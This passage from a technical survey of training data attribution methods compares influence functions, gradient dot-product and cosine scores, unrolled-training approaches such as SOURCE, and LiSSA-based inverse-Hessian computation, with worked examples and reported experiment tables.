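score = Σₖ aₖbₖ (1 − (1 − ημₖ)^T)/μₖ.

If ημₖT is much smaller than 1, the weight on direction k is about ηT, whatever the eigenvalue. If this holds for every direction, the ranking is the same as for Grad-Dot. If ημₖT is much larger than 1, and the steps are small enough for gradient descent to be stable, the weight is about 1/μₖ, as in the influence function.

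Using the identity at the final model alone is therefore appropriate when the loss has the same curvature in every direction, so that the inverse Hessian is a multiple of the identity, or when the question concerns further training so short that curvature hardly matters. Equal curvature is unrealistic for deep networks and also depends on how one scales the parameters. The further training may have to be very short. Klochkov and Liu estimated the largest eigenvalue of OPT's Gauss-Newton matrix at about 780, so ηT would have to stay far below 1/780 (about 0.0013).

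The earlier paper-and-pencil example shows the transition. The Hessian was diag(100, 1). For A, the product of the gradient components was 80 along the steep direction, and for B it was 3 along the flat one. With a step size of 0.01, the steep direction reaches its final weight of 0.01 after one step, so A scores 0.8 from then on. B scores 3(1 − 0.99^T), which is 0.03 after one step, 0.781 after 30 and 0.803 after 31, when it overtakes A. The top example changes with the length of training, even though the model and both gradients stay the same.

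Unrolling behaves like damping with λ = 1/(ηT). The next table compares the two for η = 0.1 and T = 100, which gives λ = 0.1.

| Eigenvalue | Weight after 100 steps | Damped inverse, λ = 0.1 | Undamped inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.34 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 9.09 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | undefined |
| −0.1 | 17.0 | undefined | −10 |

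For positive eigenvalues, damping approximates unrolling well. When the steps are small, the unrolled weight exceeds the damped one by at most about 30%, with the largest relative gap near μ = 1.8/(ηT). The undamped inverse is very inaccurate for small eigenvalues, because it is only appropriate if training had time to converge along almost flat directions.

For negative eigenvalues, the unrolled weight stays positive and grows with every training step, and neither inverse reproduces this behavior. The equivalence between finite training and damping therefore supports using a damped Gauss-Newton matrix more than a damped Hessian.

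### Dividing training into segments

The hand calculation holds the Hessian and the example's gradient constant, which is unrealistic over a whole training run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces SOURCE, a method that divides the run into segments and assumes that the average Hessian and average gradient are constant within each. It estimates both from saved checkpoints and averages the step size. It also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent, although successive steps start from related parameters.

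For a segment of K steps, SOURCE replaces (1 − ημ)^K with exp(−ηKμ), which is nearly the same for small steps, and applies two functions to the eigenvalues of the average Hessian:

- (1 − exp(−ηKμ))/μ weights the example's gradient within the segment.
- exp(−ηKμ) is the fraction of an earlier displacement that survives the segment.

Suppose training has two segments with ηK = 10 each, and an example appears only in the first. About 0.005% of the example's effect remains at the end of training along a direction with curvature 1 in the second segment, while 99% remains along a direction with curvature 0.001. An influence function computed at the final model cannot represent this difference between early and late examples. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to the damped influence function, except that it uses averages over training instead of the final gradient and Hessian. The training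 schedule also determines the damping, so it needs no tuning.

The SOURCE implementation uses EK-FAC, an approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors are easy to compute. With C checkpoints, SOURCE takes about C times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximation. The experiments used up to six checkpoints and three segments, on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters.

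In these experiments, the researchers retrained on 100 random halves of the data and computed the LDS. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE did better than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions on every task. With scores averaged over ten runs, it still did best on every task except CIFAR-10. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

In the most relevant comparison for the identity, the researchers corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and trained for only three epochs to avoid overfitting. TracIn beat influence functions, although influence functions had done better on the fully trained versions. The quadratic calculation suggests a change in this direction, since a short run has little time to respond to small curvatures. But TracIn used three checkpoints, so the result does not show that Grad-Dot at the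 final model would have beaten influence functions. SOURCE did best on both datasets, which suggests that a matrix can still help in short training if its weights reflect the number of steps.

SOURCE also had an advantage when a model was trained on two datasets in succession and the researchers estimated the influence of examples from the first. TRAK and influence functions had to treat the two datasets as one, under the assumption that the final parameters are optimal for both. That assumption may not hold if the model forgot some of the first dataset while training on the second.

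### Influence functions without convexity

If finite training gives weights between the identity and the inverse, very long training should give the inverse. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) proves a version of this for stochastic gradient descent without assuming a convex loss. The proof follows the parameters together with their derivative with respect to one example's weight. If the run approaches a set of local minima, the derivative approaches the influence function, computed with the pseudo-inverse of the Hessian, plus an arbitrary component along directions in which the Hessian has zero eigenvalues.

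The quadratic calculation makes most of the conditions understandable:

- The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with ηₜ = 1/t. The first part gives every positive eigenvalue time to reach its weight of 1/μ, and the second makes the noise from the batches die out.
- At the minima, the example's gradient must have no component along directions with zero eigenvalues. The weight there is ηT, so any such component would grow without limit.
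- The non-zero eigenvalues at the minima must stay above a fixed positive number. Otherwise some directions could take arbitrarily long to settle.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps must converge fast enough. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider this the most substantial condition, but much weaker than strong convexity.

The theorem also assumes smooth losses and bounded parameters and derivatives. If training converges to a saddle point, where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the derivative is expected to diverge. This matches the growing weight in the last row of the table.

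For generalized linear models such as logistic regression, the component along zero eigenvalues stays at zero throughout training, so the limit is exactly the influence function. For a network trained on a small concrete-strength regression dataset, predictions from influence functions and from unrolling had a correlation of about 90% late in training, and they agreed more closely with smaller steps. The zero-eigenvalue component, which influence functions leave out, hardly affected the predictions because the gradients of the measured outputs lay almost entirely outside those directions.

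This experiment compares two estimates with each other, so it is stronger evidence for the theorem than for the claim that influence functions predict the results of retraining. The theorem describes a limit, but ordinary training ends after a finite number of steps. In a network with many eigenvalues just above zero, most directions may still have weights near ηT when training ends, and the inverse would then give those directions too much weight.

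The result changes what an influence function should be expected to predict. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a trained model as a random draw from all the models that training could produce, and use the score to predict how this distribution shifts when an example is removed. They argue that influence functions can do this well and still fail to predict the outcome of a particular run with the same random seed, because a tiny change in the data can send that run to a different region of parameter space. Schioppa and colleagues tested this second, harder task by comparing runs with identical random choices, and found that the scores soon lost their predictive power. For a developer who retrains once, though, the average shift may be small compared with the difference between two runs.

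### Adam and its diagonal matrix

The identity in Grad-Dot comes from the update rule of gradient descent. Pruthi and colleagues note that the first-order formula should change if training uses a different update. With Newton's method, for example, a step on z moves the parameters by −ηH⁻¹g(z), so the estimated fall in test loss is η times the influence-function score. The inverse Hessian can thus describe one Newton step as well as the end point of a long run of gradient descent.

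Adam, a common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter: mᵢ, of its recent gradients, and vᵢ, of their squares, known as the second moment. Leaving aside corrections early in training and a small constant in the denominator, each step changes parameter i by −ηmᵢ/√vᵢ. If we treat vᵢ as fixed and follow only the part of the update that comes from one example's gradient, the relevance score becomes

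Σᵢ gᵢ(test) gᵢ(train)/√vᵢ,

where gᵢ is now the i-th entry of a gradient. The preconditioner is a diagonal matrix with √vᵢ on the diagonal. It is cheap to invert, and the optimizer has already computed its entries.

In the two-parameter example, suppose v is (100, 1), which makes the preconditioner diag(10, 1). A then scores 80/10 = 8, B scores 3 and C scores 5.5. A still ranks first, as it does with the identity, but its lead over B shrinks from a factor of about 27 to less than 3. Adam divides by the square root of the second moment, so it corrects for steepness less strongly than the inverse Fisher does.

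This argument has limits because momentum spreads each gradient over many later steps, and removing an example also changes v. A diagonal matrix also omits correlations between parameters, and the scores still depend on the scaling of the parameters. Pruthi and colleagues expect the checkpoint formula to keep the same form in practice under other optimizers.

Adam's matrix also matters less as training gets longer. If the unrolling is repeated with a fixed diagonal matrix D and a quadratic loss with positive curvature, the shift d stops changing only when g(z) + Hd = 0, so it still settles at −H⁻¹g(z) for any D. Before it settles, the damped approximation has H + D/(ηT) in place of H + I/(ηT). The optimizer therefore determines the weights on directions where the shift has not yet settled. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* extends SOURCE to preconditioned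 updates of this kind.

### The case for leaving the matrix out

Yang, Yue and colleagues recommend the identity for the final model without reference to short training, and they call the resulting score the Inner Product. Their paper, *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026.

They argue that the damped Hessian of a deep network may not be invertible when the damping term λ is small, and that its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity when λ is large. They add that approximations to the inverse can be unstable and have errors that are hard to measure. They settle for the agreement between an example's gradient and the gradient on a validation set (separate examples used to check the model), since people who clean datasets mainly want to know whether an example helps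 or harms.

This is a reasonable argument for simplicity, but it does not show that the identity gives the right answer. Moderate damping lies between the two extremes, and the Gauss-Newton matrix avoids the problem with small λ. The choice of matrix can also change the sign of the score. In the two-parameter example, a training gradient of (1, −5) has a raw product of 5 with the test gradient (10, 1), but a score of −4.9 with the inverse of diag(100, 1). The training example would therefore be classed as helpful under the identity but harmful under the influence function.

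Yang and colleagues first compared the scores on synthetic data with some flipped labels. For logistic regression, the Inner Product and the influence function gave almost the same ranking. For a small neural network, the influence scores mixed the mislabelled examples with normal ones, while the Inner Product separated them. Yang and colleagues suspect that errors in the approximate inverse caused the mixing, in which case the problem would lie more in the calculation than in the Hessian itself.

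Their largest comparison used image datasets with human labelling errors. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34, removed the 5% of training images with the worst scores, and retrained. They repeated this procedure five times. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three of the five settings and the average over all five. In CIFAR-10N "worst", about 40% of the labels are wrong. LiSSA is the iterative method that Koh and Liang used to apply the inverse Hessian.

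| Score used for removal | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
| Inner Product | 86.31 | 60.59 | 81.19 | 82.27 |
| Inner Product, ensemble | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.35 | 82.93 |
| TracIn | 85.18 | 56.47 | 80.12 | 80.07 |
| Influence function, LiSSA | 85.97 | 59.24 | 81.93 | 82.05 |
| Influence function, EK-FAC | 83.25 | 59.91 | 80.89 | 81.26 |
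| SOURCE | 84.02 | 58.91 | 80.57 | 81.06 |
| Squared gradient length | 85.73–86.00* | 61.56–61.99* | 81.23–81.82* | 82.22–82.45* |

\* This row covers two versions of an example's score with itself. The higher figure uses the identity, which makes the score the squared length of the gradient. The lower figure uses the inverse Hessian, estimated with LiSSA.

The Inner Product beat LiSSA by 0.22 points on average, winning in three settings and losing in two. Yang and colleagues report that it ran more than 100 times faster than LiSSA and EK-FAC. The ensemble averages the score over five copies of the model, each made by randomly setting a small share of the parameters to zero, and adds 0.66 points.

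The gain is hard to credit to gradient agreement, because the squared gradient length in the last row does not use the validation set, yet it did slightly better on average than the Inner Product. Mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients, so a score can find them without forecasting anything about a particular prediction. Removing 5% of the data could also eliminate at most an eighth of the wrong labels in the "worst" setting, so a better score could show only a small advantage.

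TracIn lowered the average accuracy here. Yang and colleagues conclude that adding scores across checkpoints mixes conflicting values from different stages of training, but Pruthi and colleagues found the checkpoints informative. The two experiments used the scores differently. Pruthi and colleagues ranked examples by each example's score with itself. Under the identity, this score is never negative, so the values from different checkpoints cannot cancel when added.

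In another experiment, Yang and colleagues defended logistic regression models against manipulated test inputs by flipping the labels of harmful training examples. The loss is convex, so the inverse Hessian exists. Average accuracy over three datasets was 78.4% with the Inner Product, 78.3% with EK-FAC and 76.0% with LiSSA. Using the inverse did not improve accuracy, even though its assumptions are most plausible in this setting. However, the inverse is meant for estimating the effect of a small change in one example's weight, and flipping many labels at once is a much larger change.

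Yang and colleagues warn that the Inner Product may fail for undertrained models, whose gradients can be noisy and a poor guide to where training will end. This is consistent with the unrolled formula, even though the formula favours the identity when training is short. "Short" refers to the training that remains after one computes the gradients, and an undertrained model may still have much training left.

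## Gradient length, cosine scores and tests of explanations

Mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients, which helps when cleaning a dataset. But long gradients make predictions harder to explain, because a training example with a very long gradient can get the highest score for almost any test input. Hanawa et al. (ICLR 2021) found in their comparison that gradient length affected the results more than the choice of preconditioner did.

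### Three tests without retraining

The comparison uses three tests, none of which requires retraining without an example:

- **Model randomization.** The scores are compared with those from a randomly initialized copy of the model. A score that reflects what the model learned should give a different ranking. A score that only compares raw inputs fails automatically, because the model plays no part in it.
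- **Identical class.** The top-scoring training example must have the class that the model predicted for the test input, whether or not the prediction was right.
- **Identical subclass.** The researchers randomly merge the original classes into two, "A" and "B", and train the model on the merged labels. The top-scoring example must then come from the same original class as the test input. If 3s and 7s both belong to A, for example, an image of a 7 should retrieve another 7. This test uses only inputs that the model classifies correctly.

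The randomization test is weak, since a ranking can change with the parameters and still be a poor explanation. The scores differ much more on the other two tests.

Hanawa and colleagues used six datasets: MNIST and CIFAR10 (images), TREC (questions), AGNews (headlines), and Vehicle and Segment (numerical features). They trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network on each, plus MobileNetV2 on CIFAR10. MobileNetV2 has 2.2 million parameters, and the other twelve models at most about 31,000. For each model they drew 500 test inputs and repeated the procedure ten times. The table shows the share of inputs that passed, averaged over the models. Relative influence, explained below, is an influence function corrected for gradient length.

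| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.31 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.18 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.40 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.66 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.75 |

The scores that need an inverse matrix cover only the twelve smaller models, because inverting the matrix for MobileNetV2 took too long. Leaving MobileNetV2 out for Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos as well would raise their subclass averages by about 0.02.

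On the CIFAR10 convolutional network, the influence function passed the class test for 10% of the inputs, the rate expected from choosing among ten classes at random. The gap widened when all ten top-scoring examples had to have the predicted class. Grad-Cos then passed for 96% of the inputs on average, Grad-Dot for 45%, the influence function for 4% and the Fisher kernel for 2%.

### Why a few examples win every time

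For the CIFAR10 network, Hanawa and colleagues compared the lengths of all the whitened training gradients with the lengths of those each score selected. Extremely long gradients were rare, but the influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot selected only examples that had them. They selected the same few training images for test images of different classes.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let u be the whitened gradient of the test input, v that of a training example we would like to retrieve, and w that of one we would not. For Grad-Dot, these are the raw gradients. The score of the good example is u · v, which is at most ‖u‖‖v‖, even if the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. The score of the bad example is ‖u‖‖w‖cos(u, w). The bad example therefore wins whenever

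‖v‖ < ‖w‖ cos(u, w).

If w is 50 times as long as v, w scores higher than v whenever its cosine with the test gradient is above 0.02, which is an angle of just under 89 degrees. An example with a long enough gradient therefore outscores every ordinary example for about half of all test inputs, because its gradient only has to point slightly towards the test gradient.

In a softmax classifier, long gradients usually come from examples the model gets wrong. The gradient is proportional to the residual, which is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the label's entry. With two classes, the residual has length 0.014 when the label's predicted probability is 0.99, and length 1.4, about 100 times as long, when it is 0.01.

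An inverse matrix can make the imbalance worse, because it enlarges the directions that an unusual example shares with few others. This plausibly explains why the influence function and the Fisher kernel did worse than Grad-Dot, which has the same problem with length but no inverse.

### Why Grad-Cos finds the right class

Grad-Cos removes the advantage of long gradients, but that alone does not explain a success rate of 99.6%. Hanawa and colleagues attribute the rest to the form of the gradient in linear softmax regression.

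Let r be the residual of an example and x its input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix is the outer product rxᵀ, with entries r_c x_j. For two examples, with residuals r and r′ and inputs x and x′, the dot product of the gradients is the sum

Σ (r_c x_j)(r′_c x′_j) = (r · r′)(x · x′),

taken over all classes c and input features j. The length of each gradient is likewise ‖r‖‖x‖. Dividing gives

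Grad-Cos = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

The residual's entry for the label is zero or negative, and all its other entries are zero or positive. If two examples have the same label, every product r_c r′_c is therefore zero or positive, and so is the cosine of the residuals. If the labels differ, the products for the two labels are zero or negative, and the cosine is often negative.

For example, suppose the model gives a test input the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so it predicts class 1 and the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Suppose it gives a training example the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the training label is class 1, the example's residual is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the cosine between the two residuals is 0.997. If only the label changes, to class 2, the example's residual becomes (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) and the cosine falls to −0.82.

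Pixel values are never negative, so cos(x, x′) cannot reverse the sign for images. The last layer of a deep classifier has the same structure, with the activations of the last hidden layer in place of x. For the CIFAR10 network, Hanawa and colleagues paired each test image with one training image of the same class and one of a different class. They found that the residual cosine also largely separated the same-class pairs from the different-class pairs in this network.

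The residual cosine alone passed the subclass test about as often as chance. This makes sense, because after the merger a 3 and a 7 have the same label and similar residuals. To find the right subclass, a score must also use the similarity of the inputs or of the network's internal activations.

### Relative influence

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, had already addressed the same problem for influence functions. They noticed that the most influential training examples are often outliers or mislabelled, and that the same few rank highly for many different test inputs. Such examples change the whole model, so they affect nearly every prediction. They instead look for the example that most affects one prediction for a given amount of change to the model.

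They propose two ways to limit the change. Both start from the influence-function estimate that adding weight ε to training example i moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹gᵢ.

If the parameters may move by at most δ, the largest allowed weight is δ/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖. The best example is then the one with the largest absolute value of

score(i, test) / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖.

Barshan and colleagues' θ-relative influence ranks examples by the cosine between the test gradient and the parameter change that each example causes.

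The other limit applies to the model's predictions. We draw labels from the model and require the average squared change in their loss to be at most δ². With the Fisher information as preconditioner, this average is

ε² gᵢᵀF⁻¹FF⁻¹gᵢ = ε² gᵢᵀF⁻¹gᵢ,

which is ε² times the example's score with itself. The largest allowed weight is therefore δ divided by the square root of the self-score, and the ranking uses

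score(i, test) / √score(i, i).

This is ℓ-relative influence. The self-score is the squared length of the whitened training gradient, so for a given test input, ℓ-relative influence ranks training examples in the same order as whitened cosine. The relative influence that Hanawa and colleagues compare with other scores is also this whitened cosine, but with the Hessian in place of the Fisher information.

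The two limits can rank different training examples first. In the earlier two-parameter case, the influence function ranks B first. Limiting the parameters gives A, B and C scores of 10, 1 and 1.27, so A ranks first, while limiting the predictions gives scores of 1, 1 and 1.22, so C ranks first. Scores under the parameter limit also depend on the parameters' units. After the earlier rescaling of the first parameter, A's score falls from 10 to 1 and C ranks first under both limits. Barshan and colleagues nevertheless found that the two versions returned visually similar examples for logistic regression on MNIST.

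They measured how often different test inputs share a top example. For 10,000 MNIST test images, the influence function selected only 2,704 distinct training images, while ℓ-relative influence selected 8,776. The average probability that the model gave to the labels of the selected images rose from 0.168 to 0.938. On CIFAR10, with a convolutional network of about 24,000 parameters, the number of distinct images rose from 2,279 to 8,336 and the average probability from 0.431 to 0.931. ℓ-relative influence therefore selects examples that the model has learned well and that are more specific to each test input.

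Barshan and colleagues also retrained the MNIST model without the top example for each of 100 test images. They measured the rise in the test loss, the distance the parameters moved, and the square root of the summed squared changes in the training losses.

| Removed example chosen by | Rise in test loss | Parameter change | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
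| θ-relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The standard errors in the first column are between 0.0023 and 0.0028, so the experiment cannot distinguish the influence function from either relative version by the effect on the test loss. The effect on the rest of the model is about a tenth as large with relative influence. The model is convex, which is where influence functions work best, but the result suggests that correcting for length need not greatly reduce the effect on the chosen prediction.

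In the most readable example, a network classifies surnames by language. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the influence function returned Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. Relative influence returned Russian names ending in "kov". The second list better explains why the model classified Vasyukov as Russian, although a developer looking for errors in the model might prefer the first.

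Barshan and colleagues argue that users would find the relative examples more intuitive, but they did not run a user study and left a large one to later work.

### What normalization repairs

Hanawa and colleagues applied two corrections for gradient length with each of the three matrices. One uses the cosine between the whitened gradients, and the other uses the negative squared distance between them. With the second, a very long training gradient gets a low score because it is far from all other gradients. The table averages the results over the twelve models for which every score is available.

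| Preconditioner | Class: dot product | Class: distance | Class: cosine | Subclass: dot product | Subclass: distance | Subclass: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Fisher | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Identity | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Correcting for length helps with every matrix, and most with the Fisher. The averages for the three cosines are also much closer together than those for the three dot products, especially on the subclass test. Much of the Fisher kernel's apparent weakness therefore comes from length. Grad-Cos differs from the ordinary influence function in both the matrix and the normalization, so comparing the two cannot show that the inverse Hessian itself makes explanations worse.

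Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the CIFAR10 convolutional network, the whitened cosine passes the class test for 93% of the inputs with the Fisher but only 12% with the Hessian, while Grad-Cos passes for 99%. Since the cosine removes the effect of length, length cannot be the Hessian's only problem on that network. On the subclass test, the whitened cosine gets 37% with the Fisher and 15% with the Hessian, and Grad-Cos gets 43%.

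The Hessian does best on some small models. The table compares subclass results for the models where the Hessian's cosine score beats Grad-Cos, with standard deviations over the ten repetitions.

| Model | Hessian cosine | Fisher cosine | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, logistic regression | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.02 |
| Vehicle, logistic regression | 0.91 ± 0.08 | 0.67 ± 0.10 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |
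| Vehicle, neural network | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |

The advantage is clear on AGNews, but on Vehicle it is small relative to the variation, particularly for the neural network. Two of the three models are logistic regressions, whose loss is convex. The Hessian may do well on these models because its inverse is easier to compute accurately, but the result for logistic regression on CIFAR10 contradicts any simple rule of this kind.

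### A puzzle in softmax regression

For softmax regression, the Hessian and the Fisher information are the same matrix. The influence function and the Fisher kernel should therefore give identical scores, and so should their cosines. In Hanawa and colleagues' results they do not. These are the success rates on the class test for the six logistic regression models:

| Dataset | Influence function | Fisher kernel | Hessian cosine | Fisher cosine |
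|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| TREC | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AGNews | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Vehicle | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Segment | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The largest gap is on CIFAR10, where the cosines score 0.13 and 0.99. With 500 inputs and ten repetitions, this gap cannot be due to chance, so the two columns must come from different matrices or from different ways of applying the inverse.

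The empirical Fisher may be the cause, but without damping it does not fit the CIFAR10 results. The CIFAR10 model has about 31,000 parameters and 5,000 training examples, so the training gradients are very probably linearly independent. If so, different training examples score zero with each other, as explained earlier, and each example's top match would have to be itself. An earlier version of the paper tested this for training examples that the model classified correctly, and the Fisher kernel failed every time on CIFAR10.

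Heavy damping does not fit the results either. It would turn the Fisher kernel into a multiple of Grad-Dot, so the kernel would pass the class test for every input on this model, as Grad-Dot does, but it passes for only 20% of them.

The cause could still be a damped empirical Fisher, different amounts of damping for the two matrices, a diagonal or otherwise simplified Fisher, or errors in the solver. The paper doesn't report the damping or how the researchers estimated the Fisher, so the cause is unsettled.

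An idealized case suggests that the Hessian's 0.13 is the more surprising of the two numbers. If the model gave all ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every input, the Hessian would split into one matrix for the classes and one for the inputs. The whitened cosine would then be the cosine of the residuals times the cosine of the whitened inputs. The residual cosine would be 1 for examples with the same label and −1/9 for examples with different labels. An image with the wrong label could therefore score highest only if its whitened input were more than nine times as strongly aligned, in the opposite direction, as that of every image with the right label. So an accurate inverse should still find the right class for most inputs. Real predictions vary between images, so this is only a reason to suspect the Hessian calculation.

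Barshan and colleagues report that the Fisher and the Hessian returned similar examples in their experiments, which also points to the implementation as the source of the gap. Until someone explains it, the gap between 0.93 and 0.12 on the CIFAR10 network is weak evidence that the Fisher gives better explanations than the Hessian. The problem with gradient length exists whatever the explanation, since Grad-Dot uses neither matrix and has it too.

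### How much the tests can show

A method could pass the class test every time without explaining anything, by giving a score of 1 to every training example with the predicted label and 0 to every other. Grad-Cos comes close to including such a rule, because the test gradient uses the predicted label and the residual cosine compares labels. Its 99.6% therefore comes partly from how the score is built.

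The subclass test is harder to pass by matching labels, but doing so still helps. AGNews has four classes, and if two of them go into each merged class, an example chosen at random from the right merged class belongs to the right original class about half the time. Grad-Cos's score of 0.65 on the AGNews neural network is less impressive against that baseline.

Comparing the inputs without using the model also does fairly well on the subclass test. Over the twelve smaller models, the plain cosine of the raw inputs passes at an average rate of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the Hessian cosine, 0.71 for the Fisher cosine and 0.77 for Grad-Cos. Hanawa and colleagues show an AGNews headline about a poll in which John Kerry widened his lead in California. Grad-Cos and the cosine of the inputs both retrieve a headline about a poll in which George Bush leads Kerry, while the influence function retrieves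 one about the death of a Greek judo athlete. The poll headline is clearly the more convincing example, but agreement with simple word matching is not evidence that the model relied on that headline.

Attribution scores can also use the model's hidden activations instead of gradients. Over the seven neural networks, the cosine of all the hidden activations averages 0.74 on the subclass test, and Grad-Cos averages 0.72. The activations do better on most of the image models, and Grad-Cos does better on the text models.

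The subclass test also assumes that the model still distinguishes the original classes after training on merged labels. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the hidden activations and found fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC but only vague ones for CIFAR10, so low scores on CIFAR10 may be due to the model as well as the method. No cosine with a preconditioner scores above 0.43 on the CIFAR10 convolutional network.

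Failing these tests is compatible with a correct forecast of retraining. Take the earlier model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and use a copy of the 3 as the test example. The influence function gives the 3 a score of 1 with its own copy but gives the 1 a score of 3. It therefore fails to rank the identical example first. Retraining confirms the order:

| Removed value | New estimate | Rise in the loss on 3 | Influence score | Cosine |
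|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |

The 1 matters most because it does the most to offset the 10. The cosine discards the gradient's length, and with it the size of the effect, so it gives all three values the same score. This loses information that would help someone decide which data to delete, but someone who wants a familiar example to compare with the prediction would naturally choose an identical value.

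Hanawa and colleagues designed the tests for users who want evidence to support a prediction. They ask readers not to reject a new score for other uses, such as data cleaning, just because it fails these tests.

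## Computing the inverse in large networks

Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos need only gradients. The other scores also need an inverse matrix, which took Hanawa and colleagues too long to compute for a network with 2.2 million parameters. Language models have billions of parameters, and one layer might have a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, or 16.8 million weights. The layer's block of the curvature matrix has a row and a column for each weight, so it has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and would fill 1.1 petabytes at four bytes per entry. K-FAC replaces the block with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which together have 33.6 million entries and take up 134 megabytes.

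No score requires the inverse itself, only its product with a gradient, the iHVP:

u = (M + λI)⁻¹ g(test).

Because M is symmetric, one can apply its inverse once to the test gradient, giving u = M⁻¹g(test), instead of applying it to every training gradient. The relevance score is then u · g(train). Wang and colleagues note that there are usually far fewer queries than training examples.

Multiplying M by a vector u also takes much less computation than writing M out in full. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, Klochkov and Liu run the network with its parameters shifted by 0.01u and by −0.01u, and divide the difference between the outputs by 0.02. This estimates how fast the outputs change along u. They multiply the result by the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs and propagate it back through the network. Each product takes three forward passes and one backward pass over a batch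 of data.

### Conjugate gradient and LiSSA

The vector u also minimizes the quadratic function ½uᵀ(M + λI)u − g(test)ᵀu, so one can find it by descending that function. Conjugate gradient, the classical method, chooses its search directions so that no step undoes the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic, it needs at most one step per distinct eigenvalue. In the two-parameter example, with M = diag(100, 1), no damping and the test gradient (10, 1), the solution is u = (0.1, 1). Starting from zero, conjugate gradient reaches (0.101, 0.010) after one step and the exact solution after two.

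Conjugate gradient only works if every step uses the same matrix, so each matrix-vector product requires a pass through the whole training set. If each step estimates M from a different small batch, the search directions are no longer conjugate. Wang and colleagues say that people usually prefer LiSSA for attribution because conjugate gradient is sensitive to this noise.

LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, is ordinary gradient descent on the same quadratic function with a new batch at every step:

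uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η[(Mₜ + λI)uₜ₋₁ − g(test)].

Here Mₜ is the estimate of M from batch t, and η is the solver's step size, which is separate from the step size used to train the network. Koh and Liang's version averages several runs to reduce noise. Public implementations usually start from u₀ = g(test), so the score before the first step is the Grad-Dot score.

In the two-parameter example, with η = 0.01, exact matrix-vector products and a start from zero, LiSSA's steps follow the same formula as the earlier unrolled training steps. The steep component reaches its final value in one step, but the flat one takes 459 steps to come within 1% of its final value.

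Users often had to guess the solver's settings. Klochkov and Liu derive them from two properties of the Gauss-Newton matrix: its largest eigenvalue μ_max and its trace Tr(M), the sum of all its eigenvalues. Random test vectors give estimates of both without forming the matrix. The conditions are:

- **Step size:** η = 1/(μ_max + λ). A much larger step overshoots along the steepest direction.
- **Batch size:** at least C·Tr(M)/μ_max, where C is a constant somewhat above 1. Klochkov and Liu use 2.
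- **Number of steps:** of the order of 1/(ηλ). They use 2/(ηλ).

The batch condition is the least familiar. It is needed because the solver can diverge on small batches even when η is right for the average matrix. Suppose every training gradient has length 10 and points along one of 100 perpendicular directions, each equally common. Every eigenvalue of M is then 100/100 = 1 and the trace is 100, so without damping η should be 1 and the batch should contain at least 200 examples. With a batch of one example, Mₜ has an eigenvalue of 100 along that example's direction. The step multiplies the error there by 1 − 100 = −99, so the solver diverges. With 200 examples, each direction occurs about twice per batch, and its eigenvalue in Mₜ averages 1.

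The following settings assume λ = 5.

| | ResNet-18 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11 million | 7 billion |
| Largest eigenvalue | about 270 | about 5,600 |
| Mean eigenvalue | 0.0013 | 0.000082 |
| Step size, at most | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size, at least | 100 images | 200 tokens |
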